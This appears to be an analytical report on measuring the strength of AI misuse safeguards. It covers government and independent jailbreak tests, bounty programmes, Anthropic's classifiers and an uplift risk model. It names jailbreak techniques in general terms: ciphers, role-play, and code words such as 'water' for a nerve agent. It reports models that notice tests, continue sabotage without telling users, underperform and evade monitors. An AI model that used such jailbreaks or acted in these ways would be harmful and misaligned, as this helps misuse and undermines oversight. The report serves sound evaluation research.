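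OpenAI says that it reproduces each reported jailbreak, fixes the weakness and tests again. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the more capable model it released in September, describes rerunning earlier jailbreaks to check that they no longer work, alongside new rounds of automated attacks. The company calls Astra significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is OpenAI's judgement of its own product, and it compares Astra only with its predecessor. In its principles, the institute calls for outsiders to gather the evidence at this point or to assess what the developer has gathered. It also sees value in publishing the final justification, with sensitive parts removed if necessary.

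### The institute's results

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of such tests. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested. These jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden information about as accurate as that from a similarly capable model with no safeguards, so by the measure described above, they recovered nearly everything the safeguards withheld.

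The effort needed to break safeguards had increased a great deal, at least in some cases. The institute compares two leading systems, released six months apart, that both had safeguards against biological misuse. Breaking them took an expert 10 minutes on the first system and more than 7 hours on the second, about 40 times as long.

Each of these times comes from a single test, and luck plays a large part in how soon a tester finds a weakness. If both systems were equally hard to break, and a break was equally likely to come at any moment, the longer time would still be at least 40 times the shorter in 2/(1 + 40) of such comparisons, or about one in twenty. So the second system was probably harder to break, but the true ratio could be far from 40, and the institute also chose which pair of tests to show. How each system was broken is better evidence than the ratio. Breaking the first only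 required finding and applying a publicly known vulnerability, while breaking the second required developing a new universal jailbreak, which the institute expects would take a novice far longer.

Both times also measure how long it took to get a high rate of compliance. The UK AI Security Institute's summary of the results, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, cautions that compliance may not indicate risk, because it doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

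Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended areas, and progress elsewhere has been much more limited. The UK AI Security Institute found large differences of three kinds:

- Between developers: some recent systems fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours.
- Between topics: the same model could be far easier to break on requests outside biology, and models answered some malicious requests directly, without any jailbreak.
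- Between closed and open weights: experts broke open-weight models very quickly compared with the best-defended closed ones, and the developer can't repair a copy that somebody has already downloaded.

The institute attributes these differences mainly to how much effort each developer put into its defences and which systems and topics it chose to protect. A classifier for biology, for example, does not block harmful requests about power stations. Topics with few harmless uses may also be easier to guard, because blocking them inconveniences fewer people.

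The institute found that models' capability was only weakly related to their robustness to attack. It took attacks from a public competition it had run with the company Gray Swan AI and compared how often they worked on each model with the model's score on GPQA, a standard test of capability. Differences in capability accounted for about a tenth of the differences in robustness (R² = 0.097). The competition covered many kinds of malicious request, so the figure doesn't describe biological safeguards in particular, but it does make it hard to argue that safeguards will improve by themselves as models do. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if its user can communicate with it in a way that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand.

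The pattern continued in 2026, when the institute found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acted over many steps, The Decoder reported. The jailbreak took six hours to develop. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. This left a gap in reassessment, the fourth of the institute's own steps, because nobody outside OpenAI had checked the version that mattered to users.

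The institute still argues that strong defences on the most capable models can delay dangerous help from becoming cheap and widely available, giving governments and defenders time to prepare. A safeguard that an expert can break in seven hours might serve this purpose quite well if the people it is meant to delay are not experts.

### Running the same attacks on four models

The institute names few of the systems behind its figures, so readers can't use the figures to compare products. In July 2026, the research non-profit FAR.AI set out to make such a comparison. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it notes that developers had usually compared a model's safeguards with those of the previous version. That shows whether the safeguards have improved, but not whether they work well.

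In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built attacks from 67 components, most of them adapted from public sources. They ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen with expert guidance against each model. The requests covered five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area. The results are from the week of 13 July.

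| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000, if one exists |

The costs in the last two rows are statistical lower limits, so they aren't directly comparable to the $58 estimate. Still, the difference between the models is far too large to be explained by chance. Random search produced a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 in about 1 in 16 tries, and expert guidance produced one in about 3 in 4.

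Expert guidance mostly strengthened attacks on weaknesses that random search had already exposed. Timm and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.93 between the two methods' success rates across the ten combinations of model and area for Grok and Gemini. Cheap, automated random search may therefore be a good way to find where a weak safeguard is weakest. It does not help with the two models on which it found no universal jailbreak.

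For those two, none of the 1,000 random attacks was a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound is about 0.3% of the attacks that such a search would draw. The components allow more than 100 million valid combinations, so if the 1,000 were a fair sample of them, as many as 300,000 universal jailbreaks could remain.

The test also excluded all attacks that adapt to the model's responses, though Timm and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks can be powerful. FAR.AI describes its headline figures as those of a low-effort attacker using its own tools, and calls the leaderboard a floor. Its proposed minimum standard has the same basis, and a model can meet it without being secure.

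FAR.AI's announcement overstates one result by saying that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every area tested. In the technical report, $58 is the average cost of an attack that works in at least one area, and most of the universal jailbreaks from random search worked in only one. The cheapest single area was cyberattacks, at $24.

A newer version of a model wasn't necessarily safer. Expert-guided attacks produced ten universal biological jailbreaks of Grok 4.3 and none of Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, they produced at least as many universal jailbreaks of the newer model as of the older one. A developer could mislead customers about the model's overall safety by truthfully reporting only the improvement in biology.

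The spread also matters because attackers blocked by one model can switch to another, as FAR.AI expects them to. A perfect result for Claude Fable 5 would do little to stop an attacker willing to use Grok instead.

### The covert test by the US government

Developers know about most red-team tests and often help with them. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, tested whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would help plan attacks, without warning their developers. Its report, GAO-27-108814, became public on 18 November. According to MeriTalk, investigators randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a bombing and two to an attack on the grid. Safeguards on all four platforms refused requests, removed content or suspended accounts, but the investigators got past them and had usable information from each chatbot in less than 12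 hours of testing.

GAO tested each chatbot once, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. Outside experts who reviewed the results for GAO thought that the explosives would detonate and that the attack on the grid would have an effect. GAO called the plans largely viable, though they were far from flawless. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* mentions inaccurate maps and a date that didn't match any scheduled event. The investigators modified some of their checks for safety, and they didn't test every instruction.

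GAO agreed with Anthropic that the test captured a single point in time, included too few trials for statistical significance and couldn't support comparisons between the platforms. One success in one trial shows, with 95% confidence, only that the true success rate is above 5%. If we treat the four trials as a single group, the lower bound rises to 47%, because a 47% success rate would produce four successes in a row about 5% of the time. The test therefore provides little evidence about any one company, but it suggests that a determined team with half a day would often have succeeded against the popular chatbots of that spring.

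It is harder to tell how much the chatbots contributed. The investigators assembled the plans themselves and drew on outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI objected that the report didn't consistently separate ChatGPT's contribution from the investigators'. Anthropic asked whether the chatbots had offered any advantage over an ordinary internet search. IBTimes UK reports that GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but considered it outside the scope of the investigation. A covert tester also has no unguarded version of the model for comparison. The test therefore shows that the safeguards failed to withhold some information, but not how much that information would have helped an attacker.

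All four companies said they had since strengthened their protections. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* lists the versions tested as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which were out of date by the time the report appeared. OpenAI replayed the requests behind 325 of the reviewed responses on GPT-6 Astra and found that it generally refused more often or gave safer answers. GAO didn't verify this result. Replaying old requests also favours the newer model, since the investigators would have changed their approach if Astra had refused them.

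The covert design revealed how the companies respond to a suspicious customer, which a cooperative test would probably have missed. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and the auditors couldn't tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors. OpenAI and others rely heavily on detecting patterns across conversations, so it would be valuable to run more tests in which the developer doesn't know who the tester is.

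### One break and many failures

A single working jailbreak shows that a safeguard can be broken. Failed attacks can put a lower limit on the effort a break requires, but no number of them can prove that a safeguard is unbreakable, because the next attacker may try something different.

If a team attacks a safeguard for T hours without breaking it, and such a team finds breaks at a steady average rate, then by the rule of three that rate is at most 3/T per hour, with 95% confidence. The average time to a break is therefore at least T/3, so 300 unsuccessful hours support a claim of at least 100 hours. This applies only to teams with the same skill, tools and access. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that in February 2026 an automated attack defeated Anthropic classifiers that had withstood over 3,700 hours of human red teaming with only one fully successful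 attack. The automated attack had taken months to develop and was run from accounts exempt from bans.

Two competent tests of GPT-5.5 appear to disagree. Timm and colleagues also ran their attacks on this older model and found no universal jailbreak in any area, while the institute had developed one for cyberattacks in only six hours. Both results can be correct. FAR.AI used a fixed set of attacks that did not adapt to the model's responses, while the institute's specialists could study this particular system and change their approach when something failed. OpenAI had also updated the safeguards after the institute's finding, so FAR.AI may have faced a harder target. Someone who saw only FAR.AI's result might reasonably have concluded that GPT-5.5 had no universal jailbreaks, which was false for at least one version of the model.

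The same may be true of GPT-5.6. According to Penligent, a security company, OpenAI's system card reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. Penligent also says that OpenAI fixed the specific attacks before release and that the institute expected further red teaming to uncover similar ones. If so, FAR.AI's clean result for GPT-5.6 Sol is evidence about low-effort, ready-made attacks on the repaired version, and the institute's experience is the better guide to what a skilled team could do with more time and access.

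The time to a first break can also overstate a safeguard's strength, because a jailbreak that took long to find takes almost no effort to copy. The institute got its 10-minute result by using a vulnerability that somebody else had already found and published. A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to break protects against novices only while the expert keeps the jailbreak secret. Once it is shared, novices can use it until the developer learns of it and repairs the weakness. Protection therefore also depends on how quickly the developer makes that repair, which a test that stops at the first break doesn't measure.

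### Models that notice the test

Misuse tests check whether a person can get past a safeguard. Other tests examine how the model itself behaves, for instance whether it would sabotage work its users have given it. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to notice that it is being tested, further complicates this second kind of test. A model that behaves well because it has noticed the test may behave differently in ordinary use.

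Researchers measure a model's awareness of being tested mainly by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts and counting how often it mentions a test. For OpenAI, the institute had GPT-5.6 Sol work as an AI research agent and looked for sabotage of safety research. When the model started from scratch, the institute found no confirmed sabotage, and the model showed awareness of the test in 3.2% of cases. When the institute placed the model in the middle of tasks where sabotage had already begun, it showed awareness in 9% of cases and actively continued the sabotage in about 1%. In 76% of the cases where it continued, it reasoned about the sabotage without mentioning it to the user.

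The observed rate of misconduct can be roughly corrected for test awareness. If a model behaves perfectly whenever it notices a test, and it notices in a share a of cases, then its rate of misconduct when it does not notice is the observed rate divided by (1 − a). If it notices 9% of the time, an observed rate of 1% becomes 1.1%, which hardly matters. If it notices 43% of the time, the rate becomes about 1.8%. This correction may understate how often the model would misbehave if it never noticed tests, because it assumes that noticing a test is unrelated to how tempting the scenario is. The scenarios that look most like traps may be those in which an unsuspecting model would have misbehaved.

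Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that a version of GPT-5.5 mentioned an alignment test in 43% of samples, compared with 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI passes on the caveat that the newer model may notice tests less often, or may notice them just as often but write it down less. In one of Apollo's assessments, GPT-5.6 Sol was completely wrong about the purpose of the test in about 70% of samples. A model that adjusts its behaviour to a mistaken guess can distort the result in either direction.

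The written reasoning is also becoming less informative. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model controls its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to violate security restrictions. But if a model seldom mentions being tested in a future evaluation, that will be weaker evidence than it would have been a year earlier.

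Bad results are somewhat easier to interpret than good ones. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A model that does this while it suspects a test is very unlikely to be behaving better than usual. But it might have treated the simulation as a game, in which case it would look more dangerous than it is. By contrast, in OpenAI's own simulation, built from more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol. The two simulations used different tasks, and neither measures how often Astra would face similar situations in use.

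Tests of the monitors that watch AI agents also depend on the testers' skill, in this case at imitating a misbehaving model. In November 2026 the institute published a case study in which the choice of simulated attack could make such a test misleading, and so undermine the claim that the monitor was reliable.

Deliberate underperformance on tests of dangerous capabilities could also lead a developer to underestimate H₀ and release a model with weak safeguards or none. The institute's Trends Report confirmed that models could underperform subtly when told to, but the institute had not detected any model doing so without being told to during its tests. In July 2026, Apollo gave GPT-5.6 Sol an incentive to answer questions wrongly, and the model's accuracy didn't drop.

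## Jailbreak bounties and public contests

A jailbreak bounty pays for successful attacks rather than hours of work, so a developer can have hundreds of people attack the same safeguard instead of a few skilled red teamers it has hired. Some may use methods the developer never thought of. If nobody claims the prize, the developer can cite their failed attempts as evidence that the safeguard works.

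When contestants fail to break a safeguard, the strength of that evidence depends on the contest's rules. The developer picks target questions that the model should refuse, and defines a win by how many of them one jailbreak must unlock and how detailed the answers must be. It also sets the prize, decides who may enter and chooses what to publish afterwards. Almost any safeguard would look strong if the prize were small enough or winning were hard enough. Anthropic published the rules and results of its classifier tests in some detail, so those tests show how these choices affect the evidence.

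### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Constitutional Classifiers screen users' requests to Claude and Claude's answers. Their "constitution" is a written list of permitted content, such as recipes for mustard, and forbidden content, such as recipes for mustard gas. Claude uses the list to write many harmless and harmful examples. Anthropic trains the classifiers on these examples and on versions of them in other languages or in the style of known jailbreaks.

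*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a prototype that Anthropic ran with HackerOne, which organises bug bounties. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 took an active part. They tried to get the prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many questions their jailbreak unlocked. A language model scored each answer by counting the key points it shared with answers from a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average. For most of the programme, participants could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

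None of the 113 reports unlocked all ten questions. Nine unlocked more than six at the half-detail standard. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no single report unlocked more than five, and no participant's combined reports unlocked more than six. The researchers estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), based on usage logs and a survey, so the headline figure of "over 3,000 hours" is cautious. But they warn that participants may have overstated their hours in the survey.

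One report appeared to succeed on all ten. Anthropic traced this to an error that let up to 128 tokens (short pieces of text) reach the user after the classifier had flagged an answer, and it didn't count the report as a universal jailbreak. Excluding it is reasonable in a test of the classifier, but an attacker could exploit a failure in any part of the system.

Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that the prototype was expensive to run and that it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which made it impractical to release. Compared with using no classifiers, an updated version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. Overblocking affected chemistry questions more than ordinary traffic. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, the updated classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

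In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack its classifiers for a week, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on the contest. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them, a two-person team, had found a universal jailbreak. It called another jailbreak borderline, partly because the entrant had to supply parts of the last answer himself. It paid the four a total of $55,000. Successful methods included ciphers, role-play and harmless code words, such as "water" for the nerve agent soman.

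Code words worked because one classifier read only the request and the other only the answer, and an answer about water looks harmless if you can't see the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced this pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. It was harder to fool but needed 50% more compute. They then reduced the compute by screening all traffic with a lighter first stage and sending only suspicious exchanges to the full classifier. In the January 2026 version, the first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the model already produces while writing its answer.

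Red teamers spent 1,736 hours on that version without finding a universal jailbreak. They found one high-risk vulnerability, defined as an attack that unlocks more than five of the eight questions, and it took 30 hours to find. The table shows the results and compute use of all the versions. Cunningham and colleagues report compute use relative to their own implementation of the older design, which guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7.

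| Version | Red-teaming effort | Universal jailbreaks | Refusals | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, invited test | over 3,000 hours | none | about 44% of traffic | high |
| Public contest, February 2025 | about 3,700 hours | 1 | up 0.38 points | up 23.7% |
| Older design on Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 queries | 4 | 0.073% of traffic | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 queries | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
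| Two-stage version | 569,000 queries | none reported in the bounty | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| January 2026 version | 1,736 hours, 198,000 queries | none | 0.05% | 3.5 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the January 2026 version uses roughly 1% as much compute as running Claude Opus 4. That version refuses about one query in 2,000, and with both figures this low, it is much easier to justify than the prototype. This is the clearest progress in the series, because the company can measure compute use and refusals on ordinary traffic without waiting for an attack.

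The improvement in robustness is less certain. Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the older design and one in the January 2026 version, but they also sent the older design three and a half times as many queries. If the two were equally hard to break per query, a result at least this favourable to the new version would occur about 15% of the time. All four universal jailbreaks were found in the older design, which would happen about 37% of the time under the same assumption. The new version may well be stronger, since it closes a known weakness, but these counts are not enough to show that it is.

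### From hours to a discovery rate

The prototype went 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak, which by the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. The 1,736 hours on the January 2026 version give a weaker bound of about 1.7 per 1,000 hours.

The public contest produced one find in 3,700 hours, or 0.27 per 1,000 hours. This is well below the upper bound on the prototype's rate, although the prototype had no finds in 3,000 hours. If the prototype had been as easy to break as the contest version, it would still have had about a 44% chance of that result. So the two results don't show that the prototype was stronger, even though it refused nearly half of all traffic.

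A rate per hour sounds reassuring until we multiply it by the effort that a popular model might attract. Suppose outsiders spend 10,000 hours a week trying to break the safeguard, which is what 250 people would spend if they did it full-time. At the rate seen in the contest, they would find

10,000 / 3,700 ≈ 2.7 universal jailbreaks a week.

Because the estimate rests on a single find, its 95% confidence interval is very wide, from about one find every 15 weeks to 15 finds a week. The estimate also depends on Anthropic's definition of a universal jailbreak. Counting the borderline jailbreak doubles it to 5.4 finds a week, and counting all four successful entries raises it to 10.8.

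The contest was easier than a real attack in two respects. Anthropic points out that an automatic grader told entrants when an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to test the instructions in practice. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In ordinary use, it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them and fix weaknesses as they appeared. The figure of 2.7 therefore applies to an unmaintained safeguard attacked by people with unusually good feedback.

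### Why hours are not interchangeable

The calculation treats every hour as equally likely to produce a jailbreak, which was almost certainly false in this contest. All four successful entrants finished in the last two days of the week. If every hour had been equally likely, each would have had a two-in-seven chance of finishing then, and all four would have done so in only about one in 150 contests. Entrants had to work through eight levels, and they presumably learned about the classifiers as they went. Anthropic also announced the cash prizes only on the third day, which may have attracted more serious competitors. Since later hours were more likely to produce a jailbreak than earlier ones, a second week might have produced more jailbreaks than the first.

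Skill matters even more. Suppose experts contribute 5% of a contest's hours and find a universal jailbreak every 200 hours on average, while everybody else never finds one. The contest as a whole would then produce one universal jailbreak per 4,000 hours, but experts working alone would find twenty in the same number of hours. Someone who knew only the contest's average would underestimate the experts' rate by a factor of twenty.

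Bounties can miss jailbreaks that other attackers find. The bounty on the two-stage version turned up no universal jailbreak in 569,000 queries, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that expert red teamers outside the bounty found several, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's automated attack also defeated Anthropic classifiers that had a long record of withstanding human testers. Hours of testing with such tools are therefore not comparable to hours of typing prompts by hand.

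Sharing methods also changes how much an hour of effort achieves. Hours spent on copied prompts add little, but an hour is much more productive when someone else has already published half of a solution. A prize for the first to succeed gives contestants a reason to keep their progress secret, while attackers who only want the answers can pool what they know.

Adding together the results of Anthropic's three best-known tests would be misleading, because the prototype, the contest version and the January 2026 version were different systems. In the later campaigns, Cunningham and colleagues also raised the maximum reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers sample questions with their scoring guides. The combined figure, one universal jailbreak in about 8,400 hours, would also leave out the five universal jailbreaks that paid testers found in two other versions.

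### OpenAI's biology bounties

Since July 2025, OpenAI has run bounties for jailbreaks that could enable biological misuse, following the pattern set by its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025). Entrants had to find one prompt that made ChatGPT agent answer ten biology and chemistry questions, starting from a clean chat. The first to succeed would receive $25,000, and $10,000 would go to the first team that got all ten answered using several prompts. OpenAI invited trusted specialists and vetted other applicants. Participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

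| Announced | Model | Challenge | Top prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | ten questions | $25,000 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | ten questions | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool | five questions | $25,000 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until 27 July | a fixed biosafety challenge | $50,000 |

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) added the condition that the winning prompt must not trigger moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept that condition but halved the number of questions. It also dropped the guaranteed prize for using several prompts, so any reward for partial success was at the company's discretion. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for other safety problems but excluded jailbreaks, referring interested researchers to the private campaigns. In July, OpenAI (2026)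 made the biology bounty a permanent private programme and doubled the prize.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the outcome of any of these bounties. The safeguards chapter of its GPT-5.6 system card, which came out on the day of the increase, covers other tests in detail but gives no bounty results. For example, OpenAI reports that its best automatically discovered jailbreak at first succeeded on 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks and on none after fixes. The larger prize doesn't show whether anyone had won, because OpenAI might have raised it after nobody won, after somebody won and it wanted more such reports, or to attract better people.

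The models in the 2025 bounties had weaknesses at some stage. OpenAI says the UK AI Security Institute's work on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of which prompted engineering fixes. But outsiders can't tell whether later bounty hunters found anything comparable.

### Does an unclaimed prize show strength?

A prize can indicate how strong a safeguard is, because someone who already has a working jailbreak, or expects to find one in an afternoon, has a good reason to submit it for $50,000. If a well-publicised prize remains unclaimed, easy-to-find jailbreaks are probably scarce, at least among the people who are eligible and willing to enter.

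The prize amounts don't support a much stronger conclusion than that. Suppose a skilled attacker can earn $100 an hour elsewhere. A $50,000 prize is worth pursuing for the money only if he expects to succeed within 500 hours, or sooner if a rival might win first. At the contest's rate of one find per 3,700 hours, a $50,000 prize would pay about $13.50 an hour. Anthropic's invited test paid out $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour of work, and the public contest paid about $15 per hour. Many people probably took part out of curiosity or for their reputation. Their work is useful to the developer, but their motives make the size of the prize a poor guide to how much effort participants made.

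A real attacker may also value success far more than a contestant does. If breaking a safeguard takes 1,000 hours of expert work at $100 an hour, the attack would cost $100,000. That is too much for someone hoping to win $50,000 but trivial for a state weapons programme.

A prize with narrow conditions can go unclaimed even when the safeguard has partly failed. In Anthropic's invited test, more than 30 reports unlocked the easiest question at the half-detail standard, but only four unlocked the hardest. When a prize requires answers to every question, the result depends largely on the hardest ones. OpenAI's single-prompt requirement also excludes a realistic attack in which someone who wants a weapon uses a different jailbreak for each step.

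Sharma and colleagues reply, in effect, that partial success helps an attacker much less than it seems to. In their simple model, an attacker must complete a long series of steps and has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each, so missing answers quickly accumulate. The model assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult. An attacker who can fill the gaps from textbooks or another chatbot would do better than the model predicts. On the other hand, many of the highest-scoring reports in the invited test made the safeguard look weaker than it was because they exploited the grader. They either reworded a question until it was nearly harmless or produced very long answers that happened to mention enough key points.

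Vetting entrants also has mixed effects. It can select people who are more skilled than the average member of the public, and it helps keep a biology bounty from training terrorists. But it excludes anyone who wants to stay anonymous, and OpenAI's terms may put off researchers who want to publish. Entrants in Anthropic's public contest found a universal jailbreak in a week, after invited testers had found none in two months, but the two groups tested different versions, so we can't attribute the result to open entry.

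Secrecy is the most serious objection, since outsiders don't know whether anyone has claimed the prize. If a developer announces nothing, there may have been no winner, several winners or hardly any entrants. Even developers that publish some results could mislead people by choosing which ones. If ten bounties each had an even chance of producing a winner, and developers announced only those without one, the public would hear of about five successes for the safeguards and no failures.

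### What a bounty would have to publish

For outsiders to use a bounty as evidence, the developer would have to commit, before the first attack, to publishing the outcome whether or not somebody wins. It would also have to identify the version being tested and state how many harmless requests that version refuses. Otherwise, a developer could test a version as strict as Anthropic's prototype and release a far more permissive one. The developer would also need to disclose any later change to the safeguard, so that readers know whether the result still applies.

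The number of people invited is of little use without the number who made a serious attempt. The developer should report how many hours those people spent and how many queries they sent, how it estimated these figures, and what skills and tools the entrants had. Anthropic did much of this for its invited test. Showing how the effort was distributed would be even more informative, because 3,000 hours from ten specialists is very different evidence from the same total from 300 beginners.

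Partial results, the scoring standard and every claim the developer rejected also matter. Anthropic explained why it did not count the report that exploited the 128-token error and why it treated only one contest entry as fully universal, but it was judging its own product. Counting a second universal jailbreak would have doubled the estimated discovery rate, so an independent judge should make such decisions. The developer should also report how long repairs took and whether the same attack, or a close variation, worked afterwards.

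None of this requires publishing the jailbreak or the dangerous answers. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an outside assessment of an OpenAI model's biological risks, gives the dates of access and the safeguard configurations. It also discloses that, with the separate classifiers turned off, an early variant of the model rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused them all. OpenAI could release the same kind of information about its bounties without making the next attack easier.

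## From the effort of an attack to the harm prevented

Red teams and bounties measure how hard a safeguard is to break, in hours, queries or dollars. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much harm that difficulty prevents. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes this as a problem of thresholds, since nobody can set a pass mark for a safeguard test without knowing what risk a given result implies. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives one way to convert effort into harm prevented, which it calls an uplift model.

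### The uplift model

Clymer and colleagues treat a safeguard as something that slows attackers down. They consider a novice attacker with a budget of less than $30,000, and they count an attempt only if he spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. His chance of success rises the longer he works. Help from an AI model shortens the work, a safeguard lengthens it again, and some attackers give up before they finish.

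The model has seven inputs.

| Input | Meaning | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| a | Attempts per year | Expert estimate |
| D | Expected damage per successful attempt | Expert estimate |
| f(t) | How the time attackers are willing to spend is distributed | Expert estimate |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t with no AI assistant | Expert estimate |
| p_pre(t) | The same chance with an unguarded assistant | Expert estimate, using capability tests |
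| Q | Dangerous requests an attacker makes per day to an unguarded assistant | Expert estimate, using capability tests |
| E(r) | Total time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests | Red-team tests |

Only the last input comes from testing the safeguard. The annual risk in any of the three situations (no assistant, an unguarded one or a guarded one) is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral multiplies the chance of success at each length of attempt by the share of attackers who stop at that length, then adds up the results to give the average chance of success per attempt. Multiplying this average by the number of attempts per year and the damage per success gives the expected damage per year.

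The success curve for the guarded assistant, p_post, comes from shifting the unguarded curve to the right:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

An attacker who makes Q requests a day needs r/Q days to make r requests. With the safeguard on, he needs those days plus the time spent on evasion to have the same chance of success. Suppose he makes three requests a day and needs 60 answers. Without the safeguard, the assistant gives him these in 20 days. If evading the safeguard for all 60 takes another 100 days, he has them after 120 days.

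The uplift of the guarded assistant is the risk it adds to a world without it:

uplift = R_post − R_none

The integral for R_none has to use p_none, the success curve without an assistant. At least one circulating version of the paper uses p_pre instead, which contradicts the paper's own definitions. With p_pre, the formula would compare a guarded assistant with an unguarded one, so the guarded assistant could never count as adding risk.

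In terms of the effectiveness formula, H₁ is R_post − R_none and H₀ is R_pre − R_none.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that 20 novices a year make a serious attempt, and that 10% of those who persist long enough succeed. The number who persist depends on how long the project takes. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Situation | Share who persist | Expected successes per year | Added by the model |
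|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 1% | 0.02 | none |
| Guarded assistant | 5% | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Unguarded assistant | 40% | 0.8 | 0.78 |

The safeguard prevents 0.70 of the 0.78 successes that the unguarded assistant would add, so it removes about 90% of the uplift.

The number of attempts and the damage per success cancel out of this percentage. With 200 attempts a year instead of 20, the safeguard would still be 90% effective, but the guarded assistant would add 0.8 successes a year, as many as the unguarded one would cause with 20 attempts. A developer can claim a percentage without estimating a or D, but has to estimate both to claim that the risk is low.

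The share of uplift that a given delay removes depends on how patient attackers are. If they give up after two months on average, and the share still trying falls exponentially, the three shares in the table correspond to projects of about 9.2, 6 and 1.8 months, so the safeguard adds about 4.2 months of work. If attackers were twice as patient, the same delay would remove only 77% of the uplift, and the guarded assistant would add about 0.25 successes a year, three times as many as before. Red teams can measure the delay, but nobody has measured how long a would-be mass murderer keeps trying.

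If someone publishes a universal jailbreak that anyone can copy, evading the safeguards takes almost no time. Attackers then persist as they would with an unguarded assistant, and the expected number of successes returns to 0.8 a year.

### When a jailbreak spreads

Clymer and colleagues simulated such a collapse. In each run, novices begin their attempts at random times, and at a chosen moment a universal jailbreak defeats the safeguards completely. Attackers who have already started keep their progress and continue as fast as someone with an unguarded assistant. The annual risk climbs quickly and then levels off at a higher rate. With the example settings, the risk took three months to cross the imaginary developer's limit.

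Attackers still need time to cause harm after they get the jailbreak, and this delay gives the developer a chance to react. Under the rule the paper proposes, a red team keeps attacking the released model, watches the internet and black markets for new jailbreaks, and feeds the results into the uplift model. If the forecast shows risk rising above the limit, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

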